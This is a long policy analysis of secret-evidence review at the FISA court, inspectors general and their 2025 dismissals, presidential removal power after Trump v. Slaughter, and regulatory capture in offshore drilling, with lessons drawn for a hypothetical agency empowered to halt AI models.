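Someone whose phone the US government taps for national-security reasons is not told beforehand and usually not afterwards, whereas the directors of a failing American bank are notified of the sealed petition against them and can oppose it. Congress created a special court for these surveillance cases in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Its judges regularly rule on classified evidence with only the government present, so their record is a good guide to how well a judge can check an order in secret.

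### Eleven judges and one party

Under the U.S. Code, the Chief Justice picks eleven federal trial judges from at least seven judicial circuits to serve on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The president has no part in choosing them. Each judge serves for up to seven years and cannot serve again.

Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section, a federal officer applies for a surveillance order with the Attorney General's approval. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds but not proof, that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using or about to use the phone line or account to be monitored. The judge must also approve the rules on what the agency may keep and share about Americans. An order can last up to 90 days against an American and up to a year against a foreign power or a foreigner working for it.

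The judge may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. A similar clause in an AI statute would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, although the word "solely" would still let officials act if they could name a second reason.

A judge who refuses an application must immediately give written reasons, and no other judge of the court may hear the same application. The government can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review. These rules are stricter than the bank procedure, in which the Treasury can amend a rejected petition and refile it at once. No opposing party is present to appeal an approval, but the court can itself refer a question of law to the Court of Review.

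The target is absent because a spy who knew about the tap would stop using the phone. Judges also approve wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases without hearing from the target, but a defendant may be able to challenge the wiretap later. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told a Senate committee in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019) that orders under the 1978 act had not faced such challenges.

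### Seven days to justify an emergency

The Attorney General can start surveillance without an order if there is no time to get one and the facts would support one. The Attorney General must tell one of the court's judges at the time and file a full application as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. The surveillance must stop when the agency has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application, or the seven days run out, whichever comes first.

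If a judge does not rule in time, the surveillance ends, whereas under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act the bank takeover goes ahead.

If the judge refuses to approve the surveillance, the government may not use the information as evidence or disclose it in any proceeding before a court, grand jury, agency or legislative committee. Federal officers also may not use or disclose what they learned about an American in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. These rules remove much, but not all, of the benefit of acting on weak grounds, because officials still know what they heard, and the Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, also assesses whether they have obeyed the ban.

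An AI statute could copy the timetable. Commerce would then have had to justify its 12 June letter to a judge by 19 June, eleven days before it lifted the controls on Fable. The remedy is harder to copy. A law can stop the government from using what it gained from an unjustified wiretap, but a ban on using evidence would not restore the week of sales a company lost to an unjustified shutdown. The ban would still be useful if the agency had copied a model's weights or a company's records during the emergency.

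The act also bars lawsuits against phone companies for complying with an order or an emergency request, and an order must direct the government to pay them for their assistance. A cloud provider told to cut off an AI developer would want the same immunity, because the developer might otherwise sue it for breach of contract.

A more junior official gets less time. If a foreigner under lawful surveillance abroad turns up in the United States, the head of an intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours, but only if a gap would threaten someone's life or safety. An AI agency could likewise let its duty officers halt a model for a day or two and require its director's approval for a longer halt.

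### How often the judges refuse

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes yearly figures on the court's decisions. The figures below cover applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The 2025 figures appear in a Department of Justice report to Congress (2026).

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
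| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year.

By the department's own count for 2025, the judges approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight of the proposed orders. The courts' figures are very different because they also include drafts that the government abandoned and changes made at the draft stage. The government must normally submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it can revise or drop the draft if the court objects.

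Critics can cite the second count as evidence of a compliant court, since a judge who approves everything provides little oversight. The department describes the same process as "robust interaction", in which the judges' objections lead to corrections before filing. The courts' figures support the department's description, since judges changed or refused about 26% of the applications they decided in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Those percentages leave out cases where the government supplied more facts in reply to questions but did not change the proposed order.

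However, a modification can be as minor as an extra reporting requirement or a shorter time limit. And judges can correct only what they can see in the application. If an agent leaves out a fact that helps the target, the judge has less reason to question the application.

### What the judges did not know about Carter Page

This happened four times with Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Four judges approved an application and three renewals, which together allowed about eleven months of surveillance starting in October 2016.

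The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and interviews with more than a hundred witnesses. It identified seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more.

One omission changed the meaning of the evidence. The FBI cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as a sign that he was a Russian agent. It did not tell the court that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, that he had told that agency about some of these contacts, or that one of its employees had judged him candid. A Justice Department lawyer had asked about such a relationship, and the FBI agent on the case had answered that it was old and irrelevant, although the other agency had told the FBI otherwise the month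 before.

The application also relied heavily on Christopher Steele, whom a private investigative firm had hired to research Trump's ties to Russia. In August 2016 government lawyers wanted more evidence before they would apply, and Steele's reports, which reached the investigators in September, provided it. The FBI told the court that his earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who dealt with Steele said only some of it had been corroborated, and the inspector general found it had never been used in a criminal case. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI reason to doubt Steele's reports about the election, and the FBI left that out of its applications to renew the warrant.

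The inspector general found these faults by comparing the applications with the FBI's own files. The judges did not have those files, so they could not have found the faults by reading the applications more carefully. An unusual number of high-ranking officials read the first application, but this did not help because they all relied on the same incomplete account from the investigators. The same could happen under an AI law that required two boards to approve an order, if both boards worked from the agency's summary.

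Two witnesses declined to be interviewed for the review, and Horowitz, the inspector general, could not compel them. He did not speculate about whether the court would have rejected accurate applications. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance, but also no satisfactory explanation for the errors. He published the review in December 2019, more than two years after the surveillance ended.

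### Twenty-nine more applications

To find out whether the problems went beyond Page, the inspector general audited the FBI's fact-checking rules, called the Woods Procedures. The FBI adopted them in 2001 after the court complained about errors in 75 applications. An agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must check the file.

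The auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications, all concerning Americans, from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results on 30 March. The FBI could not find the original files for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst case.

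Once the judges knew, they acted quickly. Four days after the memorandum, they ordered the government to respond to its findings, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting Extension of Time* (2020) records. The FBI and the Justice Department then rechecked all 29 applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final numbers:

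- The department reported 209 errors to the court, in 27 of the 29 applications, and considered four of them material.
- In another 209 instances the file lacked a supporting document, which the FBI later found elsewhere.
- Across more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to early 2020, at least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

The department concluded that none of the errors undermined a finding of probable cause. That is somewhat reassuring, but the department was assessing its own applications, and some of its judgments were lenient. One application said a target had returned from a particular country of concern, when the file indicated a country on another continent, and the department counted this error as immaterial. One of the four material errors was a claim that a target had expressed support for an organisation, which omitted evidence that the remarks were meant to provoke the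 police.

The auditors chose their sample by hand, so nobody can apply its error rate to the 3,399 applications the FBI made concerning Americans in those years. They also checked only whether each file supported what the application stated, not whether the agent had left anything out. Since omissions were a large part of what went wrong in the Page case, the audit cannot show how unusual that case was.

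Lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department had already found about 390 problems in 42 applications from the same eight offices, even though they told each office in advance which application they would check. FBI headquarters recorded whether its own lawyers had done their reviews but did not analyse the results. An AI agency's inspector general should choose closed cases at random, search the agency's files for facts that it withheld from the judge, and send the findings to the court.

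### Outside advocates

In 2015 Congress gave the court a way to hear another view. The presiding judges of the court and the Court of Review must keep a list of at least five outsiders who are eligible for access to classified information and have expertise in fields such as privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. The court must appoint one as an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. It may also appoint people or organisations to provide technical expertise in any case.

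The two courts rarely appoint an advocate. In 2024 they made seven appointments, involving five people, while the surveillance court received 352 applications of all kinds. An advocate addresses only the issues the court identifies and sees only the material the court considers relevant. The government can still speak to the judge without the advocate present. The Page applications depended mainly on facts, so they would probably not have required an appointment even if the judges had followed the rule closely.

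Congress addressed part of this problem in April 2024. The presiding judge must now assign at least one lawyer to review every application to target an American. The lawyer gives the judge a written analysis of the evidence and its weaknesses, and can recommend that the government supply more evidence. The judge who heard the original application should now normally hear any request to extend it. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face at least suspension without pay or dismissal. These changes would have brought better-informed scrutiny to the first application to surveil Page. But the new lawyers have no right to search the FBI's files, so they could still miss an omission.

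The 2024 law also made an outside advocate the norm when the court reviewed procedures under Section 702, which let agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a separate order for each target. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The individual orders and the seven-day emergency procedure remain in force.

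Section 702 ended because of a dispute over an appointment, not because of the court's performance. Congress had been moving toward a three-year renewal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Democrats then refused to renew the power while Pulte was Trump's choice. The expiry date gave legislators influence over who would use the power, which a judge reviewing applications does not have. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. Members of Congress were still arguing about renewal on 20 November.

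An expiry date can also lead officials to use a power with fewer checks. Days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If Congress let an AI agency's emergency powers expire, officials could return to export-control letters.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for renewing Section 702, saying there had been no evidence of intentional abuse since the 2024 reforms. A *Reason* article excerpted in EPIC's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) questions how anyone would know if abuse had occurred. The privacy board that had warned about the programme in 2023 was "effectively gutted" in January 2025, and Trump dismissed a number of inspectors general that year.

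### A company that can answer

An AI company knows when it is under an order, because the agency has to tell it what to switch off. Once the order has taken effect, there is no reason to keep the company out of court. A judge might still need to hear the agency alone for the first few hours if advance notice would be dangerous. After that, the agency should have to give a separate justification for each piece of evidence it withholds from the company.

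The affected party often knows facts missing from the file. Page could have told a judge that he had reported his Russian contacts to another agency. Anthropic knew it could not reach Claude on the Pentagon's systems. An outside advocate would probably have known neither fact. Advocates are therefore a poor substitute for the company, though they can help with evidence the company may not see.

How much experts with security clearances can help the judge depends on the evidence. If the agency relies on a test, such as a set of prompts that gets past a model's safeguards, an expert can repeat it. The expert can also try the same request on competing models, which would have helped to settle Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable. If the agency relies on an informant who reports that foreign hackers have obtained a model, the expert has no test to repeat,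 and the judge is in much the same position as the judges in the Page case. The agency should then have to disclose whatever counts against its account. Horowitz recommended this for the FBI, which would have to identify on its request form any information that contradicts the case or bears on an informant's reliability.

The experts would be hard to find. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, so they might benefit financially if a competitor's product were withdrawn. Government specialists may have run the disputed test themselves. Because a background check could easily take longer than seven days, a court would need a list of cleared experts before the first emergency, along with rules on their shareholdings and recent employers.

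Some of the company's staff may already have security clearance, especially at a military supplier such as Anthropic. A judge could consider letting named, suitably cleared employees read the closed evidence, on condition that they not discuss it with colleagues. The agency might reasonably object if the evidence could reveal an informant. An outside advocate could then read it instead, but should hear the company's side beforehand, because the advocate could not discuss the secret material with the company afterwards. The company should still learn the agency's reasoning and method, as the EU's highest court required for Banco Popular's investors.

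The existing surveillance judges could hear such cases, since they already handle classified evidence and urgent applications. But they would have little chance to build expertise in AI, because they receive hundreds of surveillance applications a year and might see only a few AI orders.

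## Inspectors general: the 2008 bank rescue and the dismissals of 2025

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 after scandals over fraud and waste in federal departments. The act later gave Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, the right to read the FBI's files on Carter Page.

### What the 1978 act provides

In the large departments, the president nominates and the Senate confirms the inspector general. The act requires the president to choose without regard to party, based on integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, law or investigations. In many smaller agencies, the agency's head appoints the inspector general. Inspectors general work under the general supervision of the department's head, but in most departments the head may not block or halt their audits or investigations.

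The inspector has a right to the department's records. The inspector can also subpoena records from anyone else, such as an AI developer or its cloud provider, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Most inspectors can demand documents but not testimony, so two witnesses in the Page review could decline to be interviewed.

The inspector reports twice a year to the department's head, who has 30 days to pass the report to Congress and may attach comments. If the inspector finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must send the inspector's report on it to Congress within seven days. Inspectors rarely send these "seven-day letters", partly because the threat of one is often enough to make officials cooperate.

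The act lets the attorney general and the secretaries of defence, the Treasury and homeland security block an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena to protect intelligence, criminal investigations or other matters important to national security. Congress must then receive notice, normally within 30 days. The act gives the commerce secretary no such power to stop an inquiry into the June letter to Anthropic. If Congress put an AI enforcement agency inside the Pentagon or Homeland Security, that department's secretary could block an inquiry into a shutdown order on security grounds, and most shutdown orders would involve security.

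### An inspector for a $700 billion emergency

In September 2008 Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, asked Congress for authority to buy up to $700 billion of troubled mortgage assets. His three-page draft said no court or agency could review his decisions. Two weeks later Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, but it allowed limited court review, told the GAO to monitor the programme, set up a congressional oversight panel, and created a special inspector general whose only job was to watch the programme.

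The Treasury already had an inspector general, but that office also had to oversee the rest of the department. The new programme would spend a very large sum within months, through private firms that had strong reasons to overstate their health or their needs. A dedicated office could hire people who knew bank fraud and track the money after it reached the firms.

The special inspector general's office started work two months after the largest decisions of the bank rescue. In October 2008 the Treasury dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets first and committed $125 billion to shares in nine large banks. Neil Barofsky, a federal prosecutor from New York, did not take office as special inspector general until mid-December. Congress could avoid this delay with an AI agency by filling the inspector's post before the agency can issue its first order.

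In April 2009 the Treasury asked the Justice Department whether Barofsky was subject to the Treasury Secretary's supervision. Barofsky answered that Congress had put his office in the Treasury but not under its control. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, took up the matter publicly, and the Treasury withdrew its question later that year, so nobody ruled on it. An AI statute could specify in one sentence whether the inspector general is subject to the agency head's supervision.

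### The payments to AIG's trading partners

The insurer AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments and could not pay what it owed them. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged to buy the underlying investments and end the contracts. Barofsky's office examined the arrangement in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*, published a year later.

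The banks received about $27 billion and kept $35 billion in collateral that AIG had already handed over. The total was close to the full face value of investments that had lost much of their worth. New York Fed officials had asked eight of the largest banks to accept less. Seven refused, and the eighth, UBS, offered a 2% reduction if the others would match it. The officials gave up after about two days. They had decided not to use the Fed's position as a regulator to press the banks. They also wanted to treat American and foreign banks alike, and French officials had said that a French bank could not legally accept a discount.

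The New York Fed replied that it had little leverage. It had already rescued AIG to prevent a bankruptcy, so a threat to let the company fail would not have been credible, and it thought it improper to use its regulatory powers to get better terms in a commercial deal. These are respectable reasons, but the report revealed to the public that the officials had chosen an expensive policy.

The report also examined the Fed's initial refusal to name the banks, which the Fed had justified by warning that disclosure would harm AIG. Under pressure from Congress, AIG published the names in March 2009, and the predicted harm did not follow. A court can seldom test such a warning during a case, but an inspector writing a year later can compare it with what happened. A judge who hears a similar warning from an AI agency would benefit from a record of how earlier ones turned out.

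Timothy Geithner had run the New York Fed during the negotiations and was Treasury Secretary when the report appeared. Barofsky was therefore criticising the head of the department that housed his office, but he kept his job. He could not recover any of the money, because the banks had a valid contract.

### Counting convictions and dollars

The office continued long after the crisis, mostly investigating crimes. It eventually credited its investigations with more than $11 billion in recoveries, around 400 convictions and about 300 prison sentences.

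The dollar figure needs careful interpretation, partly because the office worked most of its cases jointly with the FBI, prosecutors and other agencies, so several bodies could claim the same recovery. The total also includes civil settlements by large companies as well as money taken from criminals. Because General Motors had received bailout money, the office took part in the investigation that led to GM's $900 million settlement in 2015 over faulty ignition switches, though the defect had nothing to do with the rescue. The office's earlier reports also acknowledged that offenders might never pay some of the sums courts had ordered. The convictions include swindlers who charged homeowners for fake help with the rescue's mortgage programme.

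Most of these people had defrauded the programme or its beneficiaries, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the office supervised the Treasury. The AIG report is better evidence. An AI agency's inspector general might likewise build an impressive record against chip smugglers while rarely questioning the agency's own orders.

The office once helped stop a payment before it went out. The Treasury had conditionally approved $553 million for Colonial Bank in Alabama. Investigators found a huge mortgage fraud hidden in the bank's accounts, and the Treasury never paid.

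### What an inspector cannot do

In the Colonial case, the Treasury decided to withhold the money. An inspector general cannot suspend or reverse an order, or make the agency compensate anyone. If the agency ignores the findings, the inspector can tell Congress and the public, and can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

Inspectors general also work too slowly for an emergency. The AIG report took a year. The seven-day letter is faster, but it only informs Congress. If Commerce's inspector general had sent one on the evening of the Fable order, Congress would have had it by 19 June, while the model was still offline. Congress would then have needed to pass a law to bring the model back.

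These limits are deliberate, because an inspector who could veto orders would share responsibility for them and would be a poor judge of them afterwards. But an official who can only investigate and report depends heavily on staying in office long enough to finish the report.

### Seventeen dismissals in one night

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including all but two of those at cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

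The law let the president remove inspectors general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Congress had strengthened this rule in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term. One of them had given Congress the whistleblower complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, as American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* recounts.

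American Oversight, an advocacy group, points out that some of the inspectors dismissed in 2025 had examined companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president. The Pentagon's inspector, Robert Storch, had opened a review of whether SpaceX followed rules for protecting state secrets. The inspectors dismissed in January were removed together by identical email, which is weak evidence of a motive in any one case. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The timing is more suggestive for Paul Martin, the inspector for the foreign aid agency USAID, whom Trump dismissed in February after Martin's office reported on the consequences of dismantling the agency.

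Counts of the dismissals vary. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counted the 17th removal of a Senate-confirmed inspector general only in October 2025. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) put the total at more than 20 by November, but that figure includes inspectors general whom Trump replaced as well as those he fired.

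### A violation without a remedy

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued on 12 February 2025 to get their jobs back. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). She reasoned that Trump could then send Congress the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Losing 30 days in office was not "irreparable harm", the kind of injury that justifies a court order because money cannot make up for it.

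Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the inspectors had not appealed by July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for judgment on the remaining claims.

Reyes weighed the harm to the inspectors. The notice rule also protects Congress, which would have had a month to question the president, hold a hearing or ask an inspector what work was unfinished. Back pay for the eight inspectors would not restore that month to Congress. An AI statute could set a consequence for dismissing an inspector without notice, such as requiring the inspector's office to give its open files to the GAO that day.

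### Vacancies, replacements and a budget cut

Trump left many inspector general posts empty. He sent the Senate nine nominees in 2025, and vacancies peaked at 39, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, by the watchdog group CREW. CREW doubted the independence of several nominees, including Cheryl Mason, who had advised the Veterans Affairs secretary before becoming that department's inspector general. The Senate confirmed five more inspectors general in December. In *Statement on the U.S. Senate Confirmation of Five Inspectors General* (2025), Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general, called the confirmations a step backward. Government Executive (2026) found that by May 2026 the newest nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office.

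An acting inspector is easier to replace. Trump replaced the acting heads of three offices in 2025. One was at the Education Department, where René Rocque had told Congress that officials were obstructing an inquiry into staff cuts. He also reportedly removed the acting inspector at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Bill Pulte ran.

Some inspectors nevertheless investigated powerful people. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* notes that Steven Stebbins, the Pentagon's acting inspector, completed a report very critical of Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes. Hegseth had promised to overhaul what he called a "weaponized" inspection process. The essay suggests that Stebbins was able to finish the report because the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it. Anthony D'Esposito, whose impartiality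 CREW had questioned, pursued the labour secretary while she still seemed to have Trump's favour. These cases show that an inspector who can be removed can still do the job, although nobody can count the inquiries that other inspectors decided not to open.

The administration also withheld funding from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors, sets their standards and hosts their public reports. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, wrote that the White House budget office was withholding at least $28 million and that dozens of inspectors' websites had gone offline. The budget office said the inspectors had become "corrupt, partisan", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. Collins and Grassley, two Republican senators who had helped create the council in 2008, asked the office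 to reverse the decision. In November the office released about $4.3 million to cover the period to 30 January 2026.

The council also investigates complaints against inspectors, and the GAO found that it often missed requirements when doing so (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). Supporters of a Republican bill to abolish the council cited this finding. In September the House Oversight Committee approved the bill, which would let the White House oversee the inspectors (American Oversight, *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). Careless handling of complaints is a good reason to reform the council, but not to put the president's staff in charge of officials who investigate the president's appointees.

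### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, its five members served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

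Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for subordinates he cannot dismiss. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, so its members exercise executive power and the president may dismiss them at will.

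The Court did not set the limits of this principle. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. She also argued that the framers had disagreed about removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

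Officials appointed by a department head, known as inferior officers, present a harder question. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman considered the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor appointed by the attorney general, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026). He rejected the government's argument that the Constitution let it ignore her civil-service protections (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). A federal personnel board had accepted that the attorney general could dismiss immigration judges without restriction, but the full Federal Circuit agreed in June to reconsider the matter (Bloomberg Law, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). On 17 November the D.C. Circuit was still weighing what *Slaughter* meant for members of two small government boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

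### Who could dismiss the officials of an AI agency

An agency that orders companies to stop training or withdraw models would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could give its leaders fixed terms, but the president could remove them before those terms ended.

| Official | Can the president dismiss this person at will? |
|---|---|
| Single head of an AI agency | Yes, under a line of cases that predates *Slaughter* |
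| Member of a board that issues orders to companies | Almost certainly |
| Inspector general appointed by the president | Yes, though the law requires notice to Congress |
| Inspector general appointed by the agency's head | Unsettled |
| Head of the GAO | No, only Congress can |
| Federal judge | No, only Congress can, by impeachment |

The third row would probably stay the same even if Congress allowed dismissal only for misconduct. Inspectors issue subpoenas to private parties and investigate crimes, which look like executive work, although an inspector could argue that auditing an agency is different from giving orders to companies. Appointment by the agency's head might allow stronger protection, since Furman's reasoning covers a prosecutor appointed that way, but it would also let the head choose who judges the head's own orders.

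Congress can still control how a board acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules on how many members must be present, or a supermajority vote that requires support from the minority party. Either would slow the agency down. If the statute required minority votes and a president dismissed the minority members, as Trump did at the FTC, the agency could not stop a dangerous model. Requiring votes from two boards, as Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act does, is also a weaker check when the president can dismiss the members of either one.

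### Independence or control

The argument for presidential control is strongest for the person who gives the orders. If the head of an AI agency were independent, the president could disclaim a bad order, and voters would have no way to punish the person who gave it. Roberts also observed that officials freed from the president often become more dependent on Congress, whose members have donors and local employers to think about. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's inspector general until Trump dismissed him in January 2025, supported the government in the inspectors' lawsuit. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that removal at will is the constitutional default and that it applies to inspectors.

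Slaughter had told NPR that preserving the FTC's independence was vital, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A president who controls the head of an AI agency can likewise demand an order against a company that criticises him or prevent one against a company that supports him. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, although the D.C. Circuit later disagreed about the related measure. Elections are a slow remedy for one unjustified order, and a president in a second term cannot stand again.

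The argument for control by an elected president is much weaker for the inspector, who gives no orders for which voters need to be able to punish a president. The inspector's reports give voters and Congress the facts they need to hold the president responsible, and a president who can dismiss the inspector without notice can keep those facts from them. Presidents have a legitimate interest in removing an incompetent or biased inspector, and they can still do so if they have to give Congress their reasons a month beforehand.

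Since Congress probably cannot make the inspector hard to dismiss, it could give part of the work to people the president cannot dismiss. The GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and a statute could require it to review every emergency AI order by a fixed date, as Title II does for every takeover. The GAO could not suspend an order, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A judge, whom the president also cannot dismiss, can suspend an order, but only if someone brings a case.

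## The 2010 drilling moratorium: a captured regulator and a halt struck down in court

In June 2010, fifteen days after companies sued, a federal judge blocked an emergency halt to deepwater oil drilling, but drilling did not resume. The Minerals Management Service, the agency in charge of the industry, had both promoted and policed offshore drilling for 28 years.

### One agency for revenue and safety

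The Service, part of the Interior Department, auctioned offshore tracts to oil companies, approved their wells, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the proceeds. By 2010 it was taking in about $13 billion a year, 95% of everything Interior collected. A presidential commission later concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It also lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules.

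Interior's inspector general twice reported on close ties between the agency's staff and the industry. Three reports in September 2008 dealt mainly with the royalty-in-kind programme, whose staff of about 50 collected royalties from companies in oil and gas instead of cash. The Center for Effective Government noted that nearly a third of the staff had socialised with, and taken gifts from, companies they did official business with. Two former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges, according to the Interior Department's *Report of Misconduct Involving Oil and Gas Royalty Collections*. In *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* (2008), the inspector general described a "pervasive culture of exclusivity" but stressed that most of the programme's staff had taken no part.

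Those employees handled revenue, but a later report, *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010), concerned safety inspectors. Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, places in shooting contests and a trip to a college football game. One wrote in 2006 that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The district manager said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known the people they inspected since childhood.

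The gifts mostly stopped after January 2007, when the Service dismissed Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Howard had accepted about $6,700 in trips and other gifts from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He then improperly ordered Rowan to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at the company's request. The order seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million from insurers.

### What counts as evidence of capture

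A regulator can be captured without bribes. An agency that oversees drilling needs inspectors who understand the equipment, and most people who do have worked in the industry. These inspectors check the work of former colleagues, who may also be their next employers, and they can come to see a violation as the company does.

Proving that this has changed an agency's decisions is much harder. Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because the industry has deliberately made it so, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that they concede probably no case meets this test without controversy. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) compares the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father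 and son days before the father's murder. The quarrel is a reason to suspect the son, but not enough to convict him.

A Lake Charles case shows how hard it is to prove that a conflict of interest affected inspections. In June 2008 an inspector began negotiating a job with Island Operating, a company whose platforms he inspected. He inspected four more of its platforms before he left and found no violations, after recording 16 in 47 earlier inspections of the company's platforms. He had a clear conflict of interest, but four inspections are too few to show that he went easy on the company. At his earlier rate, he would have found only one or two violations in four inspections, and none about a quarter of the time. Investigators also checked 556 files for inspection forms that company staff had filled in, but could not establish any fraud.

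Howard's order to Rowan is better evidence, because a favour followed the gifts. But it was a single decision, and the likely losers were insurers.

Carrigan explains the agency's leniency differently in *Reform in Real Time*, arguing that elected politicians and the public also wanted more drilling. Congress waived royalties on some deepwater leases in 1995. Between 1996 and 2009 it held only one hearing with the agency's staff that gave real attention to regulation, compared with 22 in the previous fourteen years. Presidents Bush and Obama both moved to open more of the seabed to drilling. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, more Americans prioritized energy production over the environment than the reverse. An agency that follows such signals may be neglecting safety while doing what voters and their representatives asked.

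Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it harmful overall. The inspector general's findings support a charge of weak capture in the offices examined, but they do not show that gifts or friendships caused the 2010 disaster. An AI agency's inspector general could test whether such ties affect decisions by checking whether staff act less often against companies where they have worked or applied for jobs than against others.

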